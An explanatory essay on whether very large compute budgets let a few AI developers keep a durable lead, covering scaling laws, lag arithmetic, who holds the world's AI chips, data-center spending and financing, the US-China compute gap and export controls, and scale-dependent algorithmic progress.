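# Could very large compute budgets give a few actors a durable lead toward advanced AI?

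## Compute, and what it means to lead

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence. To build a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, a developer sets up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Specialized chips then adjust those numbers repeatedly until the network predicts an enormous body of text well. The chips are expensive, and the largest models occupy tens of thousands of them for weeks or months, which only a handful of companies can afford. Researchers disagree about whether this spending buys a lasting lead or one that rivals close within months. The answer affects how many companies and governments will control very capable AI, and how much warning the rest of the world gets before a dangerous capability spreads.

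The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists algorithms and data alongside compute as ingredients of AI, but compute accounts for most of the spending. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks what goes into AI, estimates from press reports that the developer Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, about $6.8 billion of it on compute.

Compute also accounts for most of the differences in performance among frontier models, the most capable models of a given moment. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much training compute, release date, the developer's know-how and model-specific factors each contributed to scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. Training compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the differences at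 the frontier, while know-how mattered much more among less capable models. The sample leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have since become the norm. With ten of them included, frontier progress depended somewhat less on scale, though scale remained the largest driver. The compute figures for the biggest proprietary models are outsiders' estimates.

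### Where the compute goes

Developers use compute in three ways. The best known is the training run, the computation that produces one AI model. Before that, developers run experiments, which include doing trial runs at various sizes, generating machine-made training data, and building whole models that they never release. After training, they use compute to answer users' requests, which specialists call inference. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development and half for inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

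Final training runs account for a small share of what AI developers spend on research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, of which 9.6 percent went to the final runs behind released models. The shares were 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they went public. These are shares of dollars, and the final run's share of the actual arithmetic is probably larger, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a carefully tuned final run does. Even so, a rival that matches the leader's biggest training run may have matched only a minor part of the leader's compute, and the leader uses much of the rest to find out what to train next.

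Researchers measure compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents before adding them up. As a rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of that size would take about 39 days on 100,000 H100s running at 30 percent of their peak.

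### From compute to capability

Developers are willing to make such large bets because the return on compute is fairly predictable. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates a model's error to the compute, data and parameters used to train it. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible part of the error by roughly the same proportion. More compute therefore reliably helps, but each further cut of the same proportion takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

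In the exam data, Mertens and colleagues found that ten times the compute multiplies a model's odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, with release date and developer held fixed. A model that gets half the questions right, after a correction for lucky guesses, would get about 69 percent right with ten times the compute and about 83 percent with a hundred times. Ten times the compute therefore does not make a model ten times as good, and whether the gain matters depends on what the model becomes able to do.

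Developers also improve their methods. This algorithmic progress lets them reach the same performance with less compute, for instance through a better network design or a better filter on the training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats each innovation as shifting the whole curve that links compute to capability, which divides the compute needed for any given level of capability by some factor. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by that factor. A developer that trains with 10²⁶ FLOP, using methods three times as efficient as last year's, has 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute by last year's standard. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool, defines effective compute as the physical FLOP that a given level of performance would have required if algorithms had not improved.

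Effective compute puts money, chips and ideas on a single scale, treating a good idea as equivalent to more chips. This is a simplification, but it is mostly suitable for comparing developers.

### Three things called a lead

The word "lead" covers at least three different things in this debate, and some of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

One way to measure a lead is by the ratio of compute budgets. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) treats a tenfold disadvantage as typical for a "compute-poor" developer, noting that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. This ratio measures inputs rather than results, and it can change quickly. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. At those rates, Anthropic would close a twofold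 gap with OpenAI in about two and a half years, even if the relative quality of their ideas stayed the same.

People also use "lead" to mean a lag in months, which is the time a follower takes to reach a level of capability after the leader does. In October 2026, the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking and cyber-defense skills. A lag is useful because it describes results, but it doesn't show whether the follower is catching up.

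In the strongest sense, a lead is an advantage that rivals cannot reverse, whatever they spend. It might come from customers who find it too costly to switch, or from AI systems good enough to speed up their owner's next round of research. No benchmark score could establish that a lead is irreversible, because that depends on every future attempt to catch up.

From here on, a "durable" lead means a capability advantage that persists or grows even though rivals are trying to close it. This is close to the last sense above but easier to check. A tenfold budget doesn't qualify by itself, but a steady lag does if the rivals are really trying to catch up. A lead at the frontier can therefore be durable even though the leader's advantage in any single capability is temporary. For example, if a follower stays exactly one year behind for a decade, the leader holds a durable lead the whole time, but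 the follower matches everything the leader can do within a year of its first appearance.

### Cheaper for followers, better for leaders

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) describe how the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance falls over time. Training a program to sort photographs from the standard ImageNet collection with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Costs fall because improved hardware provides more operations per dollar and improved algorithms get more performance from those operations. The longer 2023 version of the paper expresses performance as p = fₐ(fₕ(i)), where i is the investment, fₕ gives the operations it buys, and fₐ gives the performance those operations yield. Pilz and colleagues call the combined function compute investment efficiency.

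The improvement lowers the price of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can afford that level, which is the access effect. The same improvement also gives every developer, including the biggest spender, a better model for the same money, which is the performance effect.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate both effects with an unnamed "Capability X" and three kinds of developer: a very large investor, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can reach X. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches it first, then the company, and finally the individual. By then, the other two have moved on to models well beyond X. Cheaper training has given all three the capability without changing their order.

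Both effects follow almost by definition once costs fall for everyone, so neither is an empirical finding. Pilz and colleagues present their curves as conceptual and make no claim about the slopes. Their argument depends on three explicit assumptions: each developer's budget stays constant, all developers benefit equally from efficiency gains, and nobody can use a model that somebody else trained. None of these holds in practice. Leaders have raised their budgets faster than others have and increasingly keep their best methods to themselves, which widens the gap. Some developers narrow it by publishing their models' parameters, which lets followers use a trained model without paying to train it.

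How much a compute lead matters also depends on the task. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that extra compute could add very little. Where performance has a ceiling like this, followers catch up because the leader can barely improve. But in a contest that rewards only the winner, such as high-speed trading, a small advantage can be worth a great deal. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary for general readers, Heim and Pilz accordingly make no forecast, calling it "far from clear" how competition between developers will evolve.

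### Turning a ratio into months

The two effects come without dates, but a little arithmetic supplies them. Suppose the leader has R times the follower's effective compute, and both multiply theirs by a factor g every year. After t years the follower has grown by gᵗ. It reaches the level where the leader stands today when gᵗ = R, that is, after

t = ln R / ln g years.

A usable figure for g comes from Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post by Scott Alexander that draws on Epoch AI's data. Compute grows 3.6 times a year and is used 3.0 times more efficiently each year, so g is about 10.7. A tenfold lead then amounts to ln 10 / ln 10.7, or 0.97 years, which rounds to one year. As long as both sides keep growing at that pace, the ratio stays at ten and the lag stays at one year.

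If the follower's budget stays fixed, its effective compute still grows 3.9-fold a year, because chips get cheaper, say by 1.3 times a year, and algorithms improve 3 times a year. The access effect therefore takes ln 10 / ln 3.9, or about 1.7 years, to bring the follower to the level that the tenfold larger budget bought at the start. Over the same period, the leader's effective compute, still growing 10.7-fold a year, increases about 55-fold. The follower's lag starts at one year and grows by roughly five months each year.

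| Leader's budget relative to follower's | Lag if both grow 10.7-fold a year | Time for a follower with a fixed budget to reach the leader's starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.5 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 20 months |
| 100 times | 23 months | 41 months |

The lag grows with the logarithm of the budget ratio, so a hundredfold advantage produces only twice the lag of a tenfold one. Slightly outspending a rival gives a lead of a few months, and even a hundredfold advantage gives about two years if the rival can keep growing its budget at the same pace. The two columns differ in whether the rival can keep raising money and finding chips.

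These rates are illustrative, and other defensible rates would change the results. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49 times a year since 2023, which would shorten the fixed-budget follower's wait from 1.7 years to about 1.5. The same dashboard reports that the training compute of frontier language models is growing fivefold a year. That would raise g from 10.7 to 15 and shrink the tenfold lead to ten months. The rate of algorithmic progress is the least certain. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites published estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At 60-fold, a tenfold budget would give a lead of about five months. The leader would still have ten times the follower's effective compute, but the follower would close that gap in less time because everyone's effective compute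 would be growing faster.

The formula also assumes that both sides benefit equally from every new method, so it could err in either direction. Some innovations may help more at larger scale. *Keeping up with the GPTs* puts the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in this class, while *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the general question as open. If such innovations are common, a threefold yearly gain is too high an estimate for a small developer. Distillation could make the formula underestimate a follower's progress, because a follower that trains its model on a stronger model's outputs can gain some of the capability that the leader used its compute to develop.

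## How concentrated AI computing power is, and whether it can stay so

The arithmetic above was based on an assumed tenfold compute advantage. Whether a developer can keep such an advantage depends on who has the world's AI chips now and who gets future ones.

Companies rarely publish how many chips they use, so outsiders estimate it from power capacity, cloud bills and chip sales. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) combines this evidence for the five developers with the most compute. By its count, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Fewer were running, because buyers need weeks or months to install a chip after delivery. About 16 million were in operation if that delay was one quarter, or about 12 million if it was two. The totals for individual developers are even less certain, and Epoch AI calls them more tentative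 than its usual data.

### Who uses the chips

OpenAI has disclosed the most about its compute. The data centers it rents had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 0.2 at the end of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the 2025 capacity could power about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the specifications of Nvidia's main servers and an assumed mix of chip generations. The same method gives 400,000 for 2024 and 100,000 for 2023, so OpenAI's compute has roughly quadrupled each year. Epoch AI got a similar number for 2025 by applying plausible rental prices to the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute that year. If OpenAI counted cooling and other overhead in its 1.9 gigawatts, the true number could be up to 30 percent lower. Including the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers would raise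 the estimate by about 25 percent.

The evidence on Anthropic is less direct. OpenAI staff estimated in an internal memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about 70 percent of OpenAI's, while press reports put Anthropic's cloud bill at just over 40 percent of OpenAI's. A rival's memo is weak evidence by itself. But one Amazon campus in Indiana held about 500,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic, which also rents many chips elsewhere, so a total above one million H100-equivalents is plausible.

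| Developer | H100-equivalents available at the end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Anthropic | probably over 1 million | rival's memo, cloud bills, one large campus |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | two well-documented data centers in Memphis |
| Google DeepMind | slightly under half of Google's chips | Google's statements on how it divides its chips |
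| Meta Superintelligence Labs | roughly half of Meta's chips | analysts' estimates from mid-2025 |

Google owns more AI compute than any other company, about a quarter of the world total, or five million H100-equivalents. But about half of its capacity goes to its cloud business, much of it for outside customers, and some of the rest runs recommender systems, which choose what users see. Epoch AI therefore can't tell whether Google DeepMind, the division that builds the Gemini models, has more compute than OpenAI, even though Google owns about three times as much as OpenAI rents. Meta owns about a tenth of the world total, or 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and also uses many of its chips to rank posts and advertisements.

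OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20 to 30 percent of the world's operating AI compute. The frontier divisions of Google and Meta used roughly another 15 percent, so the five best-resourced developers together used less than half. The rest probably serves smaller language-model developers, companies that run open-weight models, recommender systems, and AI for images, biology and robotics. The leaders can therefore grow for some time by taking over chips that others use today.

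### Owning and renting

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whereas Google and Meta mostly own theirs. Renting lets a developer grow quickly without building its own data centers, as long as its revenue and investors cover the bill. It also makes the developer dependent on its suppliers, some of which are competitors. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic and also develops Gemini, which competes with Anthropic's models.

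Compute can move quickly from one AI company to another. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, built a data center called Colossus 1 to develop its own models. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 made up nearly half of xAI's compute. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, a direct competitor, along with part of the newer Colossus 2. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than twice what it spent on compute in 2025, and Epoch AI suspects the price includes a large premium. xAI is still competing, though, and plans to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

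The deal is evidence both for and against a durable lead. It shows that owning chips did not keep xAI level with the leaders, and that a developer with less compute can catch up by outbidding others. But because owners rent to whoever can pay most, compute can also become more concentrated among users even when ownership stays the same. Long-term contracts limit how much compute can change hands this way, since they already tie up much of the world's cloud capacity.

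### The spending behind it

Four companies pay for most of the new data centers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had combined capital spending of over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. For the whole year, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Google $195 to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 to $145 billion. The total is $720 to $740 billion, compared with $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*). All four have indicated that they will spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a total of $1 trillion is likely.

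These sums somewhat overstate the growth in compute. They include buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. For example, of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud division. Prices have also risen. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, attributed $25 billion of the company's planned spending for 2026 to higher prices for memory chips and other components. But each dollar buys more computing power every year. Taking both spending and chip improvements into account, Epoch AI expects the world's stock of AI compute to roughly triple in 2026, as it did in 2025.

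Few developers could match this spending from their own funds. A newcomer can rent computing power instead, but must then compete for it with OpenAI and Anthropic. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers those two developers the most likely cause. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the world's capacity to serve language models grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. In such a shortage, developers with little revenue lose access first.

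### A narrower bottleneck in chip production

Chip production is far more concentrated than chip use. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80 to 95 percent. Nvidia designs its chips but has them made by TSMC, a Taiwanese company that produces about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

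Nvidia's position is the easiest of the three to challenge. When IAPS described the market, Google rented out its AI chips, called TPUs, but did not sell them. Google has since begun to sell complete TPU systems, and *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these sales contributed meaningfully to its cloud revenue growth in the third quarter. Anthropic also runs many of its models on chips designed by Amazon. More designs give buyers more choice but do little to raise the total number of advanced chips, because TSMC makes Google's chips as well as Nvidia's.

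Neither TSMC nor ASML builds frontier models, so their dominance does not favor any one developer. But it does limit how fast the world's total compute can grow, however much leading developers are willing to pay, and it gives governments a few places to cut off a whole country's supply.

### Could two developers take most of it?

OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI asks what would happen if they went on growing faster than everyone else. Suppose they start at 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI has done, while the world's stock triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 each year:

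share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

The share doubles when (4/3)ᵗ = 2, which takes ln 2 / ln (4/3), or about 2.4 years. Epoch AI rounds this to 2.5. After five years the formula gives 84 percent, which Epoch AI's summary lists as "~80%". Eight months later the two companies' share would exceed 100 percent, so at least one of the growth rates has to change before then.

The result depends heavily on a small difference between two large growth rates. If the two developers' computing power grew 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, they would still have less than half of the world total after five years.

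| Years from the start | Share if the two grow fourfold a year | Share if they grow 3.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 23% |
| 2 | 36% | 27% |
| 3 | 47% | 32% |
| 4 | 63% | 37% |
| 5 | 84% | 43% |

Epoch AI calls the projection naïve and offers it as an illustration. The assumption of fourfold growth looks reasonable for 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, triple its 2025 spending. Some outside analysts expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have five to six gigawatts each by December, which would roughly quadruple their computing power once better chips are included. OpenAI has forecast internally that its capacity will reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. If this means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025 to 2027, compared with threefold a year over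 the previous two years.

The projection also leaves out competition for chips from the rest of the industry. Google, Meta and xAI want more compute too, and if all of them expand faster than the world's total compute grows, the unclaimed chips will run out sooner and no two developers will get 80 percent.

### What limits the growth

Once the leaders use most of the world's AI compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world makes chips. Sustaining fourfold annual growth would then require total AI spending to more than double every year, even after allowing for better chips. Epoch AI estimates that AI capital spending will approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, close to 8 percent of today's world output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible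 only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically.

A slowdown of this kind would stop the leaders' share of compute from rising but would not lower it. If everyone's growth slowed to the same rate, two developers with 60 percent of the world's compute would still have 60 percent. Progress would also continue, because even constant spending adds new chips every year and the chips keep improving.

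Construction time may slow the leading developers before a lack of money does. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. A developer that needs less than $30 million of compute can rent it almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year, and building a $3 billion data center takes one to two years. A project of $10 billion to $30 billion may need its own power plant and take two to three years. A project of around $300 billion needs new chip factories, which take four to five years. Investors also want to see what one stage earns before they pay for the next, so longer projects delay their decisions. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's compute, then growing 2.2-fold a year in dollar terms, would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030 if the trend continued, but that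 the longer waits would delay this to around 2035.

The predicted slowdown has not happened so far. OpenAI plans to spend three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025, which is faster growth than the 2.2-fold rate the calculation started from. Builders have also beaten typical schedules. For example, xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. The argument may still hold for the next tenfold increase, because it depends on power plants and chip factories, which are harder to build quickly than data centers.

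Long waits help followers in part, because the leader faces the longest delays first. A rival with a tenth of the compute can still expand by renting or buying capacity that already exists. But long waits also favor companies that order early, and the biggest have ordered a great deal. By the end of September 2026, according to Fitzgerald, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations. A rival that decides to spend heavily in 2027 will find that others have already reserved much of the supply.

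Power is a large part of the delay. For OpenAI to grow from 1.9 to 12 gigawatts, its suppliers would have to find about ten gigawatts in two years, the output of ten large power stations. The largest US plants have taken two to six years to build. Meta has complained of growing competition for land, power and skilled workers, and Microsoft spent less than analysts expected in its latest quarter partly because other companies delivered capacity late.

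Investors have also become less patient. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent, spent an amount on property and equipment equal to 121 percent of the cash its operations generated. Rijo reports that the company raised $28.7 billion by issuing debt and $12.4 billion by selling new shares. Alphabet's stock then fell almost 13 percent in a day, which erased $500 billion of market value. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) attributes the fall partly to slower growth in the search business, so investors were not reacting only to AI spending. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the year, and its shares also dropped. Microsoft's shares rose because its cloud revenue had grown by 48 percent.

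The four big spenders' combined free cash flow over the previous twelve months fell to $62 billion, from $209 billion a year earlier. They can borrow, and most have excellent credit. But The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* describes a warning from the rating agency Moody's that AI spending plans could threaten the credit quality of the four companies and of two smaller cloud providers, Oracle and CoreWeave. Another agency, S&P Global, has cut Oracle's rating to one notch above junk. OpenAI and Anthropic do little of this borrowing themselves, but they depend on it because they rent computing power from the companies that do. If lenders lost confidence, it would therefore slow these leading developers as well as the companies they rent from, while Google, which owns its chips, would keep what it had already built.

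### The gap between the United States and China

Between countries, the concentration is greater and governments have more influence over it. Three published estimates put the American advantage over China at fivefold or more. The IAPS essay puts the American share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity at 75 percent and China's at 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the ratio at roughly seven to one, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one. The estimates differ in date and probably in what they count, so they don't establish that the gap is growing.

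It is hard to infer a single developer's compute from a national total. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. Based on the shares above, all of China's compute would be about 8 to 15 percent of the world total, and OpenAI alone uses 10 to 15 percent. If China took chips away from every other use, its pooled effort would therefore have about as much compute as one leading American developer.

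China's own chips explain much of the gap. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China. They used satellite images to count the cooling units on and around the buildings. The size and number of these units indicate how much heat the buildings can shed, and so how much power the computers inside can use. They ruled out one zone with too little cooling for modern AI servers, and looked for water vapor and moving fans as signs that the other buildings were running. They then combined the power estimate with Huawei's chip sales at the time each building opened.

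The resulting estimate was about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together equal about 81,000 H100s. That is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world. The 90 percent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and even the upper end is about an eighth of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, an increase of about 75 percent over a period in which the world's total compute may more than triple.

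Huawei makes fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and they are less powerful. Its 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an Nvidia H100, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 have about 2.5 times. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia and is unlikely to catch up by 2030. Huawei's main constraint is currently a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. Epoch AI expects new Chinese memory factories to narrow Nvidia's advantage in usable memory from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, however, the compute Nvidia gets from each gigabyte of memory would rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. If memory remains the limit, Nvidia's overall compute advantage would therefore shrink only by about half.

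China's great strength is electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a vast expansion of its power supply that could help it narrow the AI gap. Plentiful power lets Huawei run less efficient chips. The Horinger site uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.1 for OpenAI. But power can't make up for a shortage of chips. Demand in China already exceeds what Huawei can supply, and Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that the company has put off selling its AI chips abroad.

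### Closing the remote-access route

Chinese developers have made up part of the shortfall by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. The Russian trade site ServerNews, citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts this remote access at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026, with 2.8 million forecast for the end of 2027 (*Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, 2026). For comparison, all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026 are equivalent to about 690,000 H100s.

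A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets this route. Earlier controls restricted chip shipments to China but left Chinese companies free to use chips remotely in other countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, or to their subsidiaries. The rule also adds license requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American buyers.

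"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. That many chips, running for 39 days at 30 percent of their peak speed, could perform a training run of about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the largest runs today. The rule adds up linked data centers, so a provider can't avoid it by splitting one customer's work among them. Data centers that already provide Chinese companies with computing power above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.

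Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, normally puts out a major release every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. This is the company's forecast for the worst case, which may not happen, since the US government may grant some licenses and some providers may evade the rule. Nor can we tell from a slower release schedule alone how much weaker the models would be. Still, the forecast suggests that Moonshot has no quick domestic replacement for the chips it rents abroad.

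If the rule works, it will concentrate compute further by political decision, which is hard to undo by spending more. Foreign data centers that lose Chinese customers will still have their chips and will look for other customers, and the developers most able to pay are the ones that already lead.

### Signs of rising or falling concentration

The most direct measure of concentration is the share of operating compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. If the projection is right, that share should rise from 15–20 percent at the end of 2025 to 20–27 percent at the end of 2026. One year's estimate won't be enough to confirm this, because uncertainty about how many chips are running can change the estimated share by a third. Two or three years of growth would be much stronger evidence.

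Rental prices will give an earlier indication. If they keep rising while developers outside the top five give up capacity or rent it to the leaders, as xAI did, use is becoming more concentrated. Falling prices would mean smaller developers can get chips again. Google's sales of TPU systems could also spread compute more widely, unless the buyers are one or two leading developers, in which case the sales would concentrate it further.

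The big cloud companies' spending plans for 2027 will show whether the financing can continue. Cuts would slow the leading tenants first, because they are planning for the fastest growth. If the cloud companies plan to spend more while their cash flow stays negative, the build-out would depend increasingly on lenders.

The first test for China comes in February 2027, when existing providers will need licenses. The American advantage will probably shrink if Chinese developers keep most of their remote compute after that date, or if Huawei's memory supply grows faster than Epoch AI expects. If Moonshot's next major release takes a year, the controls are probably working.

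## The view that the largest compute budgets keep the lead

Some researchers and AI companies expect the biggest buyers of compute to stay ahead, because a compute advantage helps its owner gain the next one. Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can use it more efficiently but probably can't make up the whole difference. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) goes further and argues that the American compute advantage over China can become a durable lead.

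A persistent lag and a growing lag are different predictions. In the formula t = ln R / ln g, the lag t stays constant as long as the budget ratio R does, so anything that stops rivals from narrowing that ratio supports a persistent lag. For the lag to grow, the leader's compute has to keep growing faster than its rivals'.

### Finding better methods takes compute

Testing ideas takes compute, which makes it harder for a developer with little compute to catch up through better ideas. Researchers usually try a change on small models first, then on larger ones to check that the gain survives. This is one reason final training runs were a small part of the research budgets that Denain and Wu examined. A developer with ten times the compute can run ten times as many experiments, or make each one ten times as large.

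Large experiments matter because some methods save proportionally more compute at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, compares the Transformer with the LSTM, the previous standard design for language models. The team trained small versions of both and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same error. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer at a lenient error target, and 29 times as much at a stricter target, which takes more compute to reach.

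A difference in slope produces this pattern. Suppose the reducible error falls as a·C⁻ᵅ with the old method and as b·C⁻ᵝ with the new one, where C is training compute and β is larger than α. The new method matches the old method's result at compute C with a smaller amount D, where b·D⁻ᵝ = a·C⁻ᵅ. The saving, C/D, is then proportional to C raised to the power 1 − α/β, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the saving by the same factor.

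Gundlach's team extrapolated these curves to 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the innovations they considered together give a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency over the LSTM. The switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain is only about 20-fold.

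If this is right, compute leads last longer than estimated earlier. The estimate of one year for a tenfold gap was based on compute growing 3.6-fold a year and better methods tripling its value for everyone, whatever their scale. If those gains came entirely from scaling up, a follower would reach the leader's present level only when its own training compute matched what the leader uses now, which would take ln 10 / ln 3.6, or 1.8 years. The actual lag is probably between one year and 1.8, and it stays constant as long as both sides grow at the same pace.

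A follower whose budget stalls would take longer to catch up. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses an earlier version of the MIT results, estimates that efficiency doubled every 7 months as compute grew along its actual path, but only every 13 months for training runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Doubling every 13 months is growth of about 1.9-fold a year, or about 2.5-fold if chips also get 1.3 times cheaper each year, as in the earlier calculation. A follower with a fixed budget would then need ln 10 / ln 2.5, or about two and a half years, to reach the starting level of a leader with ten times its budget, up from 1.7 years in the earlier calculation.

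The evidence is weaker than it appears from these numbers. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that applying the results to frontier models means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. It also suspects that much of the measured progress came from better training data, which the experiments did not test. The evidence on other innovations is mixed. Forethought cites work in which the gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, also grows with scale, but it also cites a paper in which the gain from filtering data shrinks with scale. Forethought found no conclusive evidence on how scale affects the gain from the training that produces reasoning models, which is probably the biggest recent advance.

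Past discoveries also took little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models of their time, and estimates the compute behind each original paper. A limit of eight H100s per researcher would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or a day and a half on one H100 running at 30 percent of its peak speed.

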